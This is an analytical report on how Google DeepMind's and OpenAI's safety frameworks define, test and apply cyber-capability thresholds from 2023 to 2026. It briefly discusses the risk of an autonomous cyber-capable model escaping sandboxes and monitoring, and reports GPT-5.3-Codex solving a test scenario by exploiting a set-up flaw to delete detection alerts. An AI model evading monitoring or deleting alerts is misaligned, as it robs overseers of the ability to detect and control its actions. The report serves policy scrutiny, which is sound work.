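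If the CCL is at 60 units of effective compute, the alert has to go off by 10 units at the latest. A model at 9 units might not trigger it, but the next round of tests comes at 54 units, where the alert does go off. The company is therefore sure to get a warning before the model reaches the CCL, provided it has judged the distance correctly, but the warning may be short because 54 units is already most of the way to 60.

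Later versions are looser. Version 2.0 calls for Google DeepMind to test its most powerful models "regularly" but specifies no multiple. Under version 3.0, the company assesses a new frontier model before its first use outside Google, and assesses later versions of that model if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind says that an alert threshold is set "marginally earlier" than the CCL and may draw on expert assessments and other information as well as test results.

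An alert requires Google DeepMind to assess how close the model is to the CCL, with outside experts if needed, and to draw up a response plan, but it doesn't mean that the model is dangerous. The plan's possible contents have also changed. In version 1.0, if a model set off the alert before the right safeguards were ready, the company would either pause deployment or development or add further checks to make sure that no model reached a CCL unprotected. In version 2.0, the plan "may involve" a pause, while the corresponding passage in version 3.0 doesn't mention one.

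Version 3.1 added the option of responding to an alert by updating the alert threshold, if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. This is reasonable, because every new model could trigger a threshold set too low in 2024, and the alerts would soon stop being informative. But the only safeguard against changing the threshold too readily is the company's own judgement that the CCL is still distant.

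### What version 3.1 changed for cyber

In April 2026 Google DeepMind kept the same cyber definition and mainly changed security. Since version 2.0 it has matched each CCL to a security level from the research institute RAND, whose scale grades the protection of model weights by the kind of thief it should stop. Version 2.0 matched both cyber levels to security level 2, a fairly modest standard. The company reasoned that a stolen model would help attackers but that defenders would also be improving, so the net harm from a theft was unclear and didn't justify security that would slow research.

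Level 2+ keeps that baseline and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. These may include background checks on staff with sensitive access, teams that look for insider threats, and round-the-clock incident response. The level does not include protection designed to stop state attackers, even though Google DeepMind says in the same table that well-resourced state actors might want a model that greatly assists cyber attacks. The company is relying on automated defence and adaptation by society to limit the damage.

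Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which cover harm that is "significant" but not severe and call for a proportionate version of the same process. Unlike a model that reaches an alert threshold, a model that reaches a tracked level already poses a risk that the company must assess and reduce. Google DeepMind set tracked levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for models that might evade oversight. It set none for cyber, though it may add more levels later. The framework therefore has no cyber requirement for a model whose hacking ability would do significant but not severe harm.

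The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, written by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomed both changes. It also complained that Google DeepMind hadn't explained what separates a significant CBRN risk from a severe one, and said the company could do more to justify the levels it had chosen. The first complaint applies at least as well to cyber, where "severe" is the only indication of how much harm is too much and there is no lower level to compare it with. Version 3.1 also has no number for critics to dispute, unlike version 2.0 with its tenfold figure.

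Google DeepMind may skip the full assessment before a limited release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if its governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable even assuming the model has reached a CCL. It also needs a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. This exception matters more for cyber than for most other dangers, because the people with the best claim to early access are security professionals who want the model for its hacking ability.

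### The Gemini verdicts

Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro after it had moved to the harm-based definition. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains that the company's cyber risk modelling focuses on how far the model, as part of a larger AI system, could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks. The company therefore still used the cost test from version 2.0 as a method after dropping it from the definition. This is sensible, since cheaper attacks are one of the main routes to more harm, and costs are easier to estimate than criminals' plans. But the change removed the public figure, a factor of ten, with which anyone could have compared an estimated saving. The company now decides how large a saving is enough.

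Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for the cyber uplift level but not the CCL. The result was the same for the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro (its number is unrelated to version 3.1 of the framework). According to its model card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that annotates company documents, the model was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro but "still does not reach the levels of uplift required for the CCL". The company said it was continuing to deploy cyber mitigations anyway. The framework allows for this, since it provides for safeguards before a model reaches a CCL where that seems appropriate.

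Outsiders can check little of the stated reason, because the published definition specifies only "sufficient" uplift and gives no amount for the "levels of uplift required". The repeated alert is also ambiguous. It could mean that the company had left a generous margin below the CCL, as an early warning should. It could equally mean that the models were getting close and that the company had latitude in making the final judgement. Once one model has set off the alert, a more capable successor will normally do so too, so the useful information is then how far each model remains from the CCL.

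In October 2026, Google also restricted who could use Gemini 4. In *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026), Kovacs reported that Google was giving Argon first to a select group of trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide.

The cyber assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers threat models, the comparison with the CCL, the methods for drawing out the model's full ability, and independent external testing. A separate part deals with safeguards, including how well they cover cyber misuse and withstand attempts to bypass them. The CBRN assessment also has a part on the tracked level, which the cyber assessment lacks because version 3.1 has no tracked level for cyber.

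The way Google launches a model does not show whether the model has reached the CCL. Google can restrict a model below the CCL as a precaution, and it can release one that has reached the CCL if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Vetted defenders who get access without guardrails have nearly all of the model's hacking ability, so refusals and filters offer little protection. The safety argument then depends on choosing the right users, watching for misuse and keeping the weights from being stolen.

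At the end of the month, Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon, again limiting access to vetted defenders at first. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the model scored 88.2 per cent on SEC-bench Pro and that Google ranked it ahead of rival models on vulnerability benchmarks. Such a score would be strong evidence under a threshold about finding or exploiting flaws. For the cyber uplift level, it shows only that some of the expensive work in an attack may have become cheap. Google would still have to estimate what the rest of the attack would cost, who would attempt it and how much damage they would do.

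## April 2025: OpenAI rewrites High and Critical

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, just before it released o3. The new cyber definitions kept only one of the four parts of the 2023 definitions intact. OpenAI had originally described the cybersecurity category as the risk of people using a model to disrupt computer systems, but now described it as a model's ability to help build tools and carry out operations for defence as well as attack.

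| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low and Medium | Defined | Removed |
| High: general test | None | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
| High: exploit limb | Proofs of concept for high-value exploits against hardened targets | Automated discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
| High: operations limb | End-to-end execution of a detailed strategy | Automated end-to-end operations against "reasonably hardened targets" |
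| Critical: exploit limb | Functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels "across all software projects" | The same exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Critical: operations limb | Novel end-to-end strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal | Unchanged |

### High: the volume of ordinary attacks

In 2023 OpenAI illustrated the exploit part of its High threshold with a no-click iPhone attack, which is rare and expensive. Version 2 has no such example. OpenAI was now worried that automation would increase the volume of existing kinds of attack and upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

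Suppose a five-member ransomware gang, which locks victims' files and demands payment, can manage only ten break-ins at a time because each one needs someone at a keyboard. A model that did the keyboard work might let the gang manage a thousand. The 2023 exploit criterion would not have covered these attacks, because none of them would need an exploit that anyone would pay much for. Under the 2025 wording, the model would count as removing a bottleneck.

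Discovery also counts for more in the 2025 definition. In 2023 OpenAI left vulnerability discovery out of its Low definition, and at High a model had to find exploits valuable enough to use against hardened targets. Since 2025 the vulnerabilities only have to be "operationally relevant", which presumably means useful in a real attack, and the part of the definition that covers exploits doesn't require a hardened target. That part joins discovery "and" exploitation, so finding flaws isn't enough. OpenAI's wording also leaves unclear what the model has to discover. An intruder who scans a company's network and notices an out-of-date server has discovered a vulnerability there, even if the flaw has been public for a year. If that counts, a model could reach High using only N-days.

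The two kinds of automation in the definition of High are now examples. A model reaches the level if it removes bottlenecks "including by" one of them, so OpenAI could also rate a model High for removing a bottleneck in some other way. This makes the definition more flexible but harder to apply. For example, a gang might be able to identify 500 possible victims a month, break into 20 and negotiate ransoms with 30. A model that made break-ins effortless would remove the tightest bottleneck, but the gang could then extort only 30 victims a month instead of 20, because negotiation would become the limit. OpenAI doesn't say whether that increase would be enough for a High rating.

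The word "existing" raises a similar problem. If it means the bottlenecks that exist on the day of the assessment, there may be none left for a stronger model to remove once an earlier model has removed them. OpenAI avoided this in its biological and chemical threshold by comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021, but the cyber threshold has no baseline date.

The new operations criterion also doesn't specify who plans the attack. Under the 2023 definitions, the user of a High model supplied a detailed strategy, while a Critical model devised its own. Under the new ones, a model that can plan a conventional break-in from a one-line instruction may still be only High, because the levels differ in how well defended the target is and whether the strategy is novel.

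OpenAI added a second reason for concern at High. A model with this level of cyber capability that can also act for long periods without direction might get past the sandboxes and monitoring meant to contain it, and OpenAI could then become unable to track every other risk. High cyber capability therefore requires safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, before large-scale use inside OpenAI. Neither of the other two tracked categories has this requirement in its own list of safeguards, so whether it applies depends largely on how OpenAI interprets the cyber definition.

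### Critical: from all software to many systems

Under the 2023 exploit criterion, a model fell short of Critical if there was even one program it couldn't exploit. The 2025 wording allows some failures. Testers could try a model on 40 hardened systems, and if it broke 25, they would only have to decide whether 25 is "many". Any model that met the old criterion would also meet the new one, since "all software" includes the software that critical systems run.

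OpenAI narrowed the kinds of targets that count but loosened the requirement for how many. "Real-world" excludes the deliberately vulnerable systems in capture-the-flag exercises, so a perfect score on those would not show that a model meets this part of the definition. "Critical systems" could mean the controls of a power station or water supply, or it could include software that many people depend on, such as a web browser. Such software is far easier to test, because anyone can install a browser on a spare computer.

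OpenAI kept the phrase "all severity levels" from 2023, though it is odd if taken literally. Security professionals grade flaws from minor to severe. A model that always took complete control of its target but never produced an exploit for a trivial leak would not meet the definition, despite being dangerous. OpenAI presumably meant severity up to and including the worst, but this part of the definition doesn't specify whether the model must cover the whole range in each system or only across all of them.

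OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) paraphrases this part of the definition more loosely, as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems" without "a person guiding each step". The paraphrase doesn't mention severity or critical systems, and it seems to allow a person to step in occasionally, which the 2025 wording, "without human intervention", does not.

OpenAI barely changed its rationale for Critical. It softened "would" to "could", but still wrote that exploits for "all software" could lead to catastrophe. The rationale therefore describes a much stronger model than the threshold now does. A model that breaks many critical systems may well be dangerous enough to justify the Critical level, but OpenAI didn't make that argument.

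OpenAI did not change the operations limb of Critical, but its edit to High affects how to read it. Because the new High refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, "hardened" at Critical must mean something stronger. The difference might be the presence of active defenders, but a stricter or looser division would fit the text equally well.

"Novel" is also unclear. On a strict reading, the strategy must be one that attackers haven't used before. But OpenAI gives operations "involving novel zero-days" as an example of novel ones, and every newly discovered zero-day is new by definition. If a new zero-day is enough, a model could follow a familiar plan, use one flaw it had found itself, and count as having a novel strategy.

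OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) could have settled these points. OpenAI published this separate document in May 2026 to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. Its second and third cyber tiers repeat the High and Critical wording almost exactly and add examples. The second tier's examples include "technical novelty" in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so some kind of novelty no longer distinguishes the third tier. The third tier's examples include adapting to hardened defences, which suggests defences that respond to an attacker. The framework does not define "reasonably" or "many".

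### Which verdicts would change

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (May 2025), thezvi called the cyber thresholds "reworded but essentially unchanged" and repeated earlier concerns that High might be too high and that Critical might follow it too quickly. Four hypothetical models suggest that the rewording mattered.

| What the model can do | 2023 level | 2025 level |
|---|---|---|
| Build proofs of concept for no-click phone attacks by itself | High | High, if a proof of concept counts as exploitation |
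| Find and exploit flaws in ordinary office software by itself | Probably below High | High |
| Make professional hackers ten times faster, but only with their constant help | Medium | Unclear |
| Build zero-day exploits of every severity for 50 hardened banking and power-grid systems, but not for most other software | High | Critical, if 50 is "many" |

The second and fourth models move up a level. thezvi's description is more accurate for the parts of the definitions about operations, where the wording changed less and the meaning of "hardened" was already unclear.

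Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the blog AI Lab Watch, made a different complaint about the third model in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). He wrote that the High threshold "sounds pretty vague" and requires "automating", although AI might give human hackers an enormous boost before it automates their work. The words "including by" allow OpenAI to rate such an AI High but don't require it to, and both of the examples that follow involve automation. The 2026 tier comes closer to meeting the objection because it refers to "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", but it still describes the uplift as coming from removing bottlenecks, with the same two examples.

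### How OpenAI chose what to track

Version 2 also set out a general test for which capabilities OpenAI tracks. The risk a capability creates must meet five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a framework from Meta.

The risk must be *plausible*, meaning OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm, and *measurable*, meaning tests can closely track the potential for that harm. It must also be *severe*, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 definition used the same financial figure but referred to "many individuals" rather than thousands.

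The risk must also be *net new*, meaning that nobody could bring about the outcome without frontier AI, using existing tools and resources such as those available in 2021. OpenAI also counts outcomes that weren't possible "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Criminals were already using ransomware in 2021, but under this wording a wave of ransomware a hundred times larger can qualify, as can a teenager carrying out an attack that once took a team of professionals.

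Finally, the harm must be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that people feel it at once or nobody has a feasible way to stop it. A blackout caused by hackers is immediate, and the theft of secrets can't be undone. Harm that builds slowly enough for society to respond doesn't qualify. OpenAI applies the five criteria to whole areas of risk, so a model doesn't have to meet all of them to be rated High.

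The financial part of the severity test is very hard for ordinary cybercrime to meet. At $50,000 per victim, it would take four million victims to reach $200 billion. The Frontier Governance Framework, written to satisfy regulators, covers harms starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. That $1 billion is at most a two-hundredth of the Preparedness Framework's figure, yet the two documents' cyber thresholds are almost identical. OpenAI can't have derived the thresholds' wording from both figures, and it hasn't published a calculation linking the wording to either.

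OpenAI uses the criteria to decide which areas to track, and a further distinction to separate High from Critical. High capabilities significantly increase "existing risk vectors", or routes to severe harm, while Critical capabilities create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

The cyber wording of High fits this scheme well because it refers to existing bottlenecks and existing attacks. The operations part of Critical also fits, because it requires novelty. The exploit part fits less well. The most capable government hackers could already find zero-days in particular critical systems, so a model that does the same has a precedent. One person doing it to many systems at once would be new, and OpenAI hints at this when it mentions catastrophe from "unilateral actors". But that is a difference of scale, which also defines High.

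### The loss of Low and Medium

OpenAI said it removed the two lower levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. That is true of the release rule but less true of OpenAI's monitoring, which it had strengthened partly because of Medium ratings.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) made a stronger objection in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They examined the framework using affordance theory, which describes what an object makes easy, difficult or impossible for its users. They sorted the framework's provisions by strength, from allowing an action to demanding it, and concluded that dropping the lower capability levels "encourages" OpenAI to deploy models with Medium capabilities without extra safeguards. They noted that OpenAI had released o1 after rating it Medium for biological and chemical threats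 and for persuasion.

But o1 came out under the old rules, which already permitted the release of Medium models, so the deletion didn't give OpenAI a new permission. It did leave outsiders with less information. thezvi regretted losing a scale on which people could place a model and argue about how dangerous Medium was. In cybersecurity, deep research had reached Medium only two months earlier. Under the new system, a model just above the old Medium threshold and one just short of High receive the same verdict. Readers have to work out the difference from test scores, and OpenAI doesn't say in the framework which scores would indicate High.

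OpenAI also removed the cyber scale's only explicit measure of uplift, the example of a model cutting the time an operator spends on key tasks by more than half. Only this example clearly covered Stein-Perlman's case of a model that makes human hackers much more productive.

### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

OpenAI gave four reasons for the revision. Its models had been safe until then because their abilities were limited, but it expected to have systems capable of real harm soon and would need dependable safeguards for them. It was releasing models more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up. More companies were building frontier models, so it thought developers should share their latest thinking. It had also learned from more than a year of using the first version.

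These reasons explain the new safeguards and testing methods much better than they explain the cyber edits. None of the twelve entries in OpenAI's list of changes mentions the rewritten cyber definitions, and thezvi told readers not to rely on the list because it was incomplete. OpenAI most likely rewrote High to match its new general definition and narrowed "all software projects" because no model could meet that standard, but the company hasn't confirmed either reason.

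Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that some experts praised the clearer risk categories while others saw a retreat. Much of the criticism concerned persuasion, which OpenAI stopped tracking after its recent models had reached Medium, as Axios noted. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies downgraded risks just as their models were "inching up" on them. That is a fair worry about persuasion, but OpenAI kept the cyber category and made both High and Critical easier to reach in the cases that matter most.

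Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. This could affect cyber verdicts, because a model may fall short of High as released but reach it after further training on hacking tasks. Under version 2, OpenAI tailors its testing to the access it expects attackers to have, and gives fine-tuning as an example of how it might test a model whose weights it plans to release. Someone who stole a model's weights could fine-tune it too. According to Stein-Perlman, however, OpenAI had ignored its 2023 promise to test fine-tuned models even before the change.

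Stein-Perlman and thezvi disagreed about the revision as a whole. thezvi called it on net "a step backwards" and objected that the framework covers only dangers OpenAI can name and measure in advance. Stein-Perlman thought the new version clearly better than the old, with a more sensible link between tests and safeguards, but still "totally inadequate". He worried relatively little about criminal misuse of models that OpenAI runs on its own servers, because he expected small-scale misuse to come to light first, and OpenAI could then withdraw the model. Withdrawing the model helps less against exploits than against most kinds of misuse, since an attacker keeps any working exploit they already have. Stein-Perlman thought the framework especially weak on misaligned models, because some of the suggested safeguards against them looked inadequate and OpenAI hadn't said how much assurance they had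 to provide. He was also moderately worried about the thresholds, partly because only the cyber one, which he found vague, clearly triggered those safeguards.

He also noticed that OpenAI described its test results as a lower bound on a model's ability but set no safety buffer above them to allow for better tools or methods. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds provide roughly this kind of buffer. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promised "appropriate safety margins" but did not say how large they would be.

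Because so many terms are undefined, it matters who interprets them. Coggins and colleagues emphasised that the chief executive can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and concluded that the framework "requests" some evaluations but "demands" none. Part of their reasoning, that a PDF file cannot compel anyone, would apply to any voluntary policy, however precise. Outside review could still have limited OpenAI's freedom to interpret its own words. In the 2023 framework, OpenAI promised that qualified third parties would audit the evaluations, but Stein-Perlman says it ignored that promise too. Under version 2, independent testing takes place if OpenAI judges it warranted and feasible.

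## August 2025 to March 2026: OpenAI begins treating models as High

OpenAI's April 2025 definition of High used terms that its staff had to interpret, such as "reasonably hardened" and "operationally relevant". Over the next eleven months, they tested a series of models that came progressively closer to that level. In February 2026, the company applied the High safeguards to one of these models without having established that it was High.

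### GPT-5 falls short

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it had two kinds of cyber test, capture-the-flag exercises and a cyber range. The range was an emulated computer network in which a model had to plan and carry out a whole attack. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's main reasoning version solved none of the range's five scenarios without hints. A smaller version solved one scenario in two of 30 attempts, but OpenAI gave this little weight because the scenario required only "a light degree of goal oriented behavior". OpenAI concluded that no model in the GPT-5 series was High.

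Pattern Labs, an outside security company now called Irregular, applied the definition's wording directly to GPT-5. It found that the model would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, but neither automated end-to-end operations against reasonably hardened targets nor enabled the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities. It based this on GPT-5's failure to solve any of its four hard challenges. The company used these challenges as a proxy for hardened targets, although a challenge can be difficult without involving any active defense.

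### Three skills and three tests

The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), published that November with a new programming model, explains how OpenAI got from the definition to its tests. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm by either of the two routes in the definition, found that all of them had required the same three skills, and chose a test for each skill.

| Skill | Test | How OpenAI scores it | Main limitation |
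|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering advanced exploits | Professional capture-the-flag exercises | One success in 12 attempts is enough | Isolated tasks with a scripted solution |
| Automating an attack from start to goal | Cyber range | One success in 16 attempts is enough | No defenders, and less clutter than a real network |
| Consistency, to spread the damage or avoid discovery | CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications | Every attempt counts | Web applications only, with fairly straightforward flaws |

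OpenAI ran CVE-Bench in a "zero-day" setting, in which the model gets no description of the flaw. The benchmark uses published flaws (N-days), so the test measures whether a model can rediscover a known flaw. This is easier to score than finding a new one, but may also be easier to do.

Testing for all three skills changed the definition in practice. As written, a model can reach High by automating operations "or" by automating discovery and exploitation, but the tests require both, as well as consistency. A model that was excellent at exploiting office software but couldn't navigate a network would meet the second criterion and fail the cyber range test. OpenAI's reason is that severe attacks have always taken all three skills, but the model need not supply them all, since a criminal gang could supply two itself. OpenAI could reply that a model that leaves so much to people hasn't removed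 the bottleneck.

OpenAI derived consistency from the idea of scale, since the definition itself doesn't mention it. It wrote that a pattern of mistakes, "even occasional ones", is incompatible with operations on the scale that High describes. This is convincing for a stealthy attack on a single company, where one mistake can alert the defenders. It is less convincing for mass attacks, because a gang whose model fails 98 times in 100 still gets 200 victims out of 10,000 attempts.

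The limitations that OpenAI listed also partly clarify what it meant by "hardened". In August it described one range scenario, in which network rules restricted the model's connections, as a semi-realistic test of moving through "a hardened environment". By November it said that the range did not yet represent a hardened target, because it lacked defences and monitoring that could disrupt the model. This suggests that a hardened target must be monitored. But High requires only a "reasonably" hardened target, and OpenAI didn't say how much monitoring that takes.

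Because of these gaps, OpenAI said that excelling on all three tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for High.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed six of the eight range scenarios in use that month but fell short on the other two tests. The Safety Advisory Group recommended against rating it High, asked for harder tests, and suggested that OpenAI consider routes to cyber harm beyond the two in the framework.

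### From 27 to 76 per cent

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI reported in its post *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that capture-the-flag scores had risen from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It attributed much of the improvement to compaction, which lets a model continue a task after filling its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. In OpenAI's tests, the model could fill up to ten windows.

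Other testers saw a much smaller change, or none. Irregular, which had too little time to make full use of compaction, found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max no better than GPT-5. The newer model solved nine of 17 medium challenges and none of the six hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and one hard one. The starting figure of 27 per cent also depended on the test, and it understated GPT-5's hacking ability. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), of Palisade Research, entered GPT-5 in elite hacking competitions, and in one of the year's hardest it finished 25th, ahead of 93 per cent of the human competitors.

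The score doesn't show how reliable a model is. If every exercise were equally difficult, a score of 27 per cent would mean that about 2.6 per cent of individual attempts succeeded, and 76 per cent would mean about 11 per cent. Exercises vary in difficulty, so a model probably solves some nearly every time and others never, but the score doesn't show this variation. Failed attempts have no consequences in an exercise, but they can on a monitored network. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that models could now work for long enough to make brute-force attacks possible, but that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily".

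The rise was good evidence that a model could sustain long technical work and chain several exploitation steps, since OpenAI's professional exercises require at least two such steps. This made it harder to rule out that a model met the exploit part of High, which doesn't mention hardened targets. The rise was very weak evidence about "reasonably hardened targets", since the exercises use deliberately vulnerable, undefended systems.

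### The December paraphrase of High

In the same post, OpenAI described the High level in terms that differ from the framework's in nearly every element. It said the level covers models that can "develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or "meaningfully assist" complex, stealthy intrusions into businesses or industrial sites, aimed at real-world effects.

| Element | Framework, April 2025 | Paraphrase, December 2025 | Paraphrase is |
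|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of exploit | For "operationally relevant" flaws, perhaps including N-days | Zero-day and remote | Stricter |
| Target of the exploit | Unspecified | Well-defended systems | Stricter |
| Automation of exploits | Required | Not mentioned | Looser |
| Model's part in an operation | Automates it end to end | Gives meaningful help | Much looser |
| Kind of operation | Any, against reasonably hardened targets | Complex and stealthy | Stricter |
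| Other ways of removing a bottleneck | Allowed | Not mentioned | Stricter |

A remote exploit works across a network and doesn't require the attacker to already have access to the machine. A model that could only break out of a browser's sandbox would therefore not meet the exploit half of the paraphrase, though it might meet the framework's wording. That half is close to the first part of the Critical threshold, but it doesn't require the model to succeed on "many" systems or to work without human intervention.

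The operations half, by contrast, includes uplift again, so it covers a model that makes professional hackers ten times faster but needs their constant help, a case the framework leaves unclear. However, it omits large numbers of crude attacks, the danger OpenAI had used to justify the High level in April 2025.

The omission was probably deliberate. When OpenAI described its cyber threat model two months later, it concentrated on sustained campaigns of espionage, disruption or large-scale theft, and distinguished them from "conventional cyber abuse", which included opportunistic ransomware. The paraphrase seems to reflect the company's concerns by then better than the framework does. But OpenAI returned to the framework's wording in a system card of 18 December, eight days after the post, and used it again for its verdicts of February and March 2026.

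### GPT-5.3-Codex: neither shown to be High nor ruled out

That card was the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI called the model "very capable" in cybersecurity, as it had called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but again judged its performance too inconsistent for a High rating. OpenAI expected a model to cross the threshold soon.

On 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to pass all three tests. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High, but would treat it as High because OpenAI could not "rule out the possibility". OpenAI considered passing the tests necessary but not sufficient for High, and it had no further test that could settle the matter. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was less careful, calling it "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Goldman,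 2026, *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*).

The evidence was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of the 15 range scenarios, four of them new. One of its three failures was in the scenario most like a hardened target, where a detection system could lock the model out. It had solved an earlier version by using an oversight in OpenAI's set-up to delete the alerts, but it failed once OpenAI fixed the oversight. GPT-5.3-Codex also completed none of Irregular's separate multi-stage scenarios. In *Model Evaluation*, Irregular judged the model "materially similar" to its predecessors and called the High treatment "a conservative deployment posture".

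The evidence for the other route to High was stronger. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, used the model to find previously unknown bugs in open and closed software, and saw it still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. That comes close to automating the discovery of relevant vulnerabilities, but the definition also requires exploitation, and OpenAI didn't report whether the model exploited those bugs.

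A month later, in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated a general-purpose model as High for the first time, and for the same reason. GPT-5.4 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's cyber range but better on Irregular's scenarios, where it solved five of eleven, though its average success rate was only 11 per cent. The case that a model could run whole operations was therefore stronger in March than when OpenAI first treated a model as High.

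### The unpublished pass marks

OpenAI has never published its "canary thresholds", the scores a model needs on the three tests, but the results give some idea of what they are.

| Date | Model | Verdict | Capture the flag | CVE-Bench | Range scenarios solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (main reasoning version) | Not High | 27% | Not used | 0 of 5 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Not High | 76% | Slightly below GPT-5.2-Codex | 6 of 8 |
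| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Not High | Above GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 87% | 8 of 11 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex | 90% | 12 of 15 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Treated as High | 88% | 86% | 11 of 15 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 mini | Not High | 81% | 83% | Not reported |

For capture-the-flag exercises, OpenAI treated a score of 76 per cent as insufficient and 88 per cent as sufficient. The CVE-Bench results are more puzzling, because GPT-5.2-Codex failed the consistency test with one more success than GPT-5.4 Thinking, which passed. OpenAI gave each model three attempts at each of 34 flaws, for a total of 102. The percentages correspond to 89 successes for GPT-5.2-Codex, 92 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 88 for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

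One possible explanation is that OpenAI retested GPT-5.2-Codex between its December verdict and February, when it published the 87 per cent figure. It may also look at the pattern of errors as well as their number, or it may have lowered the pass mark. On this test, only three successes in 102 separate the last model below High from the first one treated as High, a gap small enough to be chance. The range separates them much better, as GPT-5.2-Codex solved only eight of February's 15 scenarios.

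The range became harder as OpenAI added scenarios. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved nine of the 11 scenarios in use in December, or 82 per cent, and OpenAI did not treat it as High. OpenAI did treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February, although it solved only 80 per cent. The Safety Advisory Group had asked for harder tests, but they would make a pass mark on the range hard to interpret even if OpenAI published it.

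### Whether precaution lowers the threshold

OpenAI says a model can pass its three tests without being High, but since February 2026 passing them has been enough to trigger the High safeguards. The threshold in practice is therefore lower than the written one, and nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly where it is. The High label is also less informative, because it covers both GPT-5.3-Codex, which may not meet the definition, and the later, far more capable GPT-5.6 Sol. Once the safeguards are in place, OpenAI has little reason to find out whether a model meets the definition.

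However, OpenAI's 2025 framework already allowed for uncertainty. It provides for "indicative thresholds", which are test scores chosen in advance to show that a model may have reached a capability level, and for work on safeguards to begin before any formal decision. On this view, the threshold hasn't moved, and OpenAI has only chosen to risk treating a model as High too early rather than too late.

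OpenAI's reversal on biological risk suggests that the written definition still matters. OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as High for biological risk as a precaution. The definition of High in biology concerns help to novices. In March 2026 OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 had not met it, based on direct evidence from a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology tasks in a real laboratory. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the main workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet.

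Cybersecurity has had no such trial. Once a model has passed the three tests, OpenAI can't use them to show that it is below High, and Irregular's finding that GPT-5.3-Codex completed no scenario didn't change OpenAI's decision. In practice, the precaution lowers the threshold for cyber, and a model that crosses the lower threshold will probably continue to be treated as High. This is still a better policy than withholding safeguards until someone can prove they are needed.

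### A dispute over which safeguards applied

To guard against misuse, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful requests, monitored users, and at first held back full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers automate the model at scale. But the framework also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before a High cyber model is used at large scale inside the company. OpenAI said it had recently noticed that this requirement was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to pursue a long series of actions without human direction, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex was that autonomous.

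The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

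The text supports the critics' reading. OpenAI mentions autonomy when it describes the risk, but does not make it a condition for requiring safeguards. It also lists a model's lack of autonomy among the arguments it can use to show that its safeguards are adequate, which implies that the argument belongs in a safeguards report and is not a reason to skip one. OpenAI's reading has some basis, because the safeguards are meant to address a risk that OpenAI had tied to autonomy.

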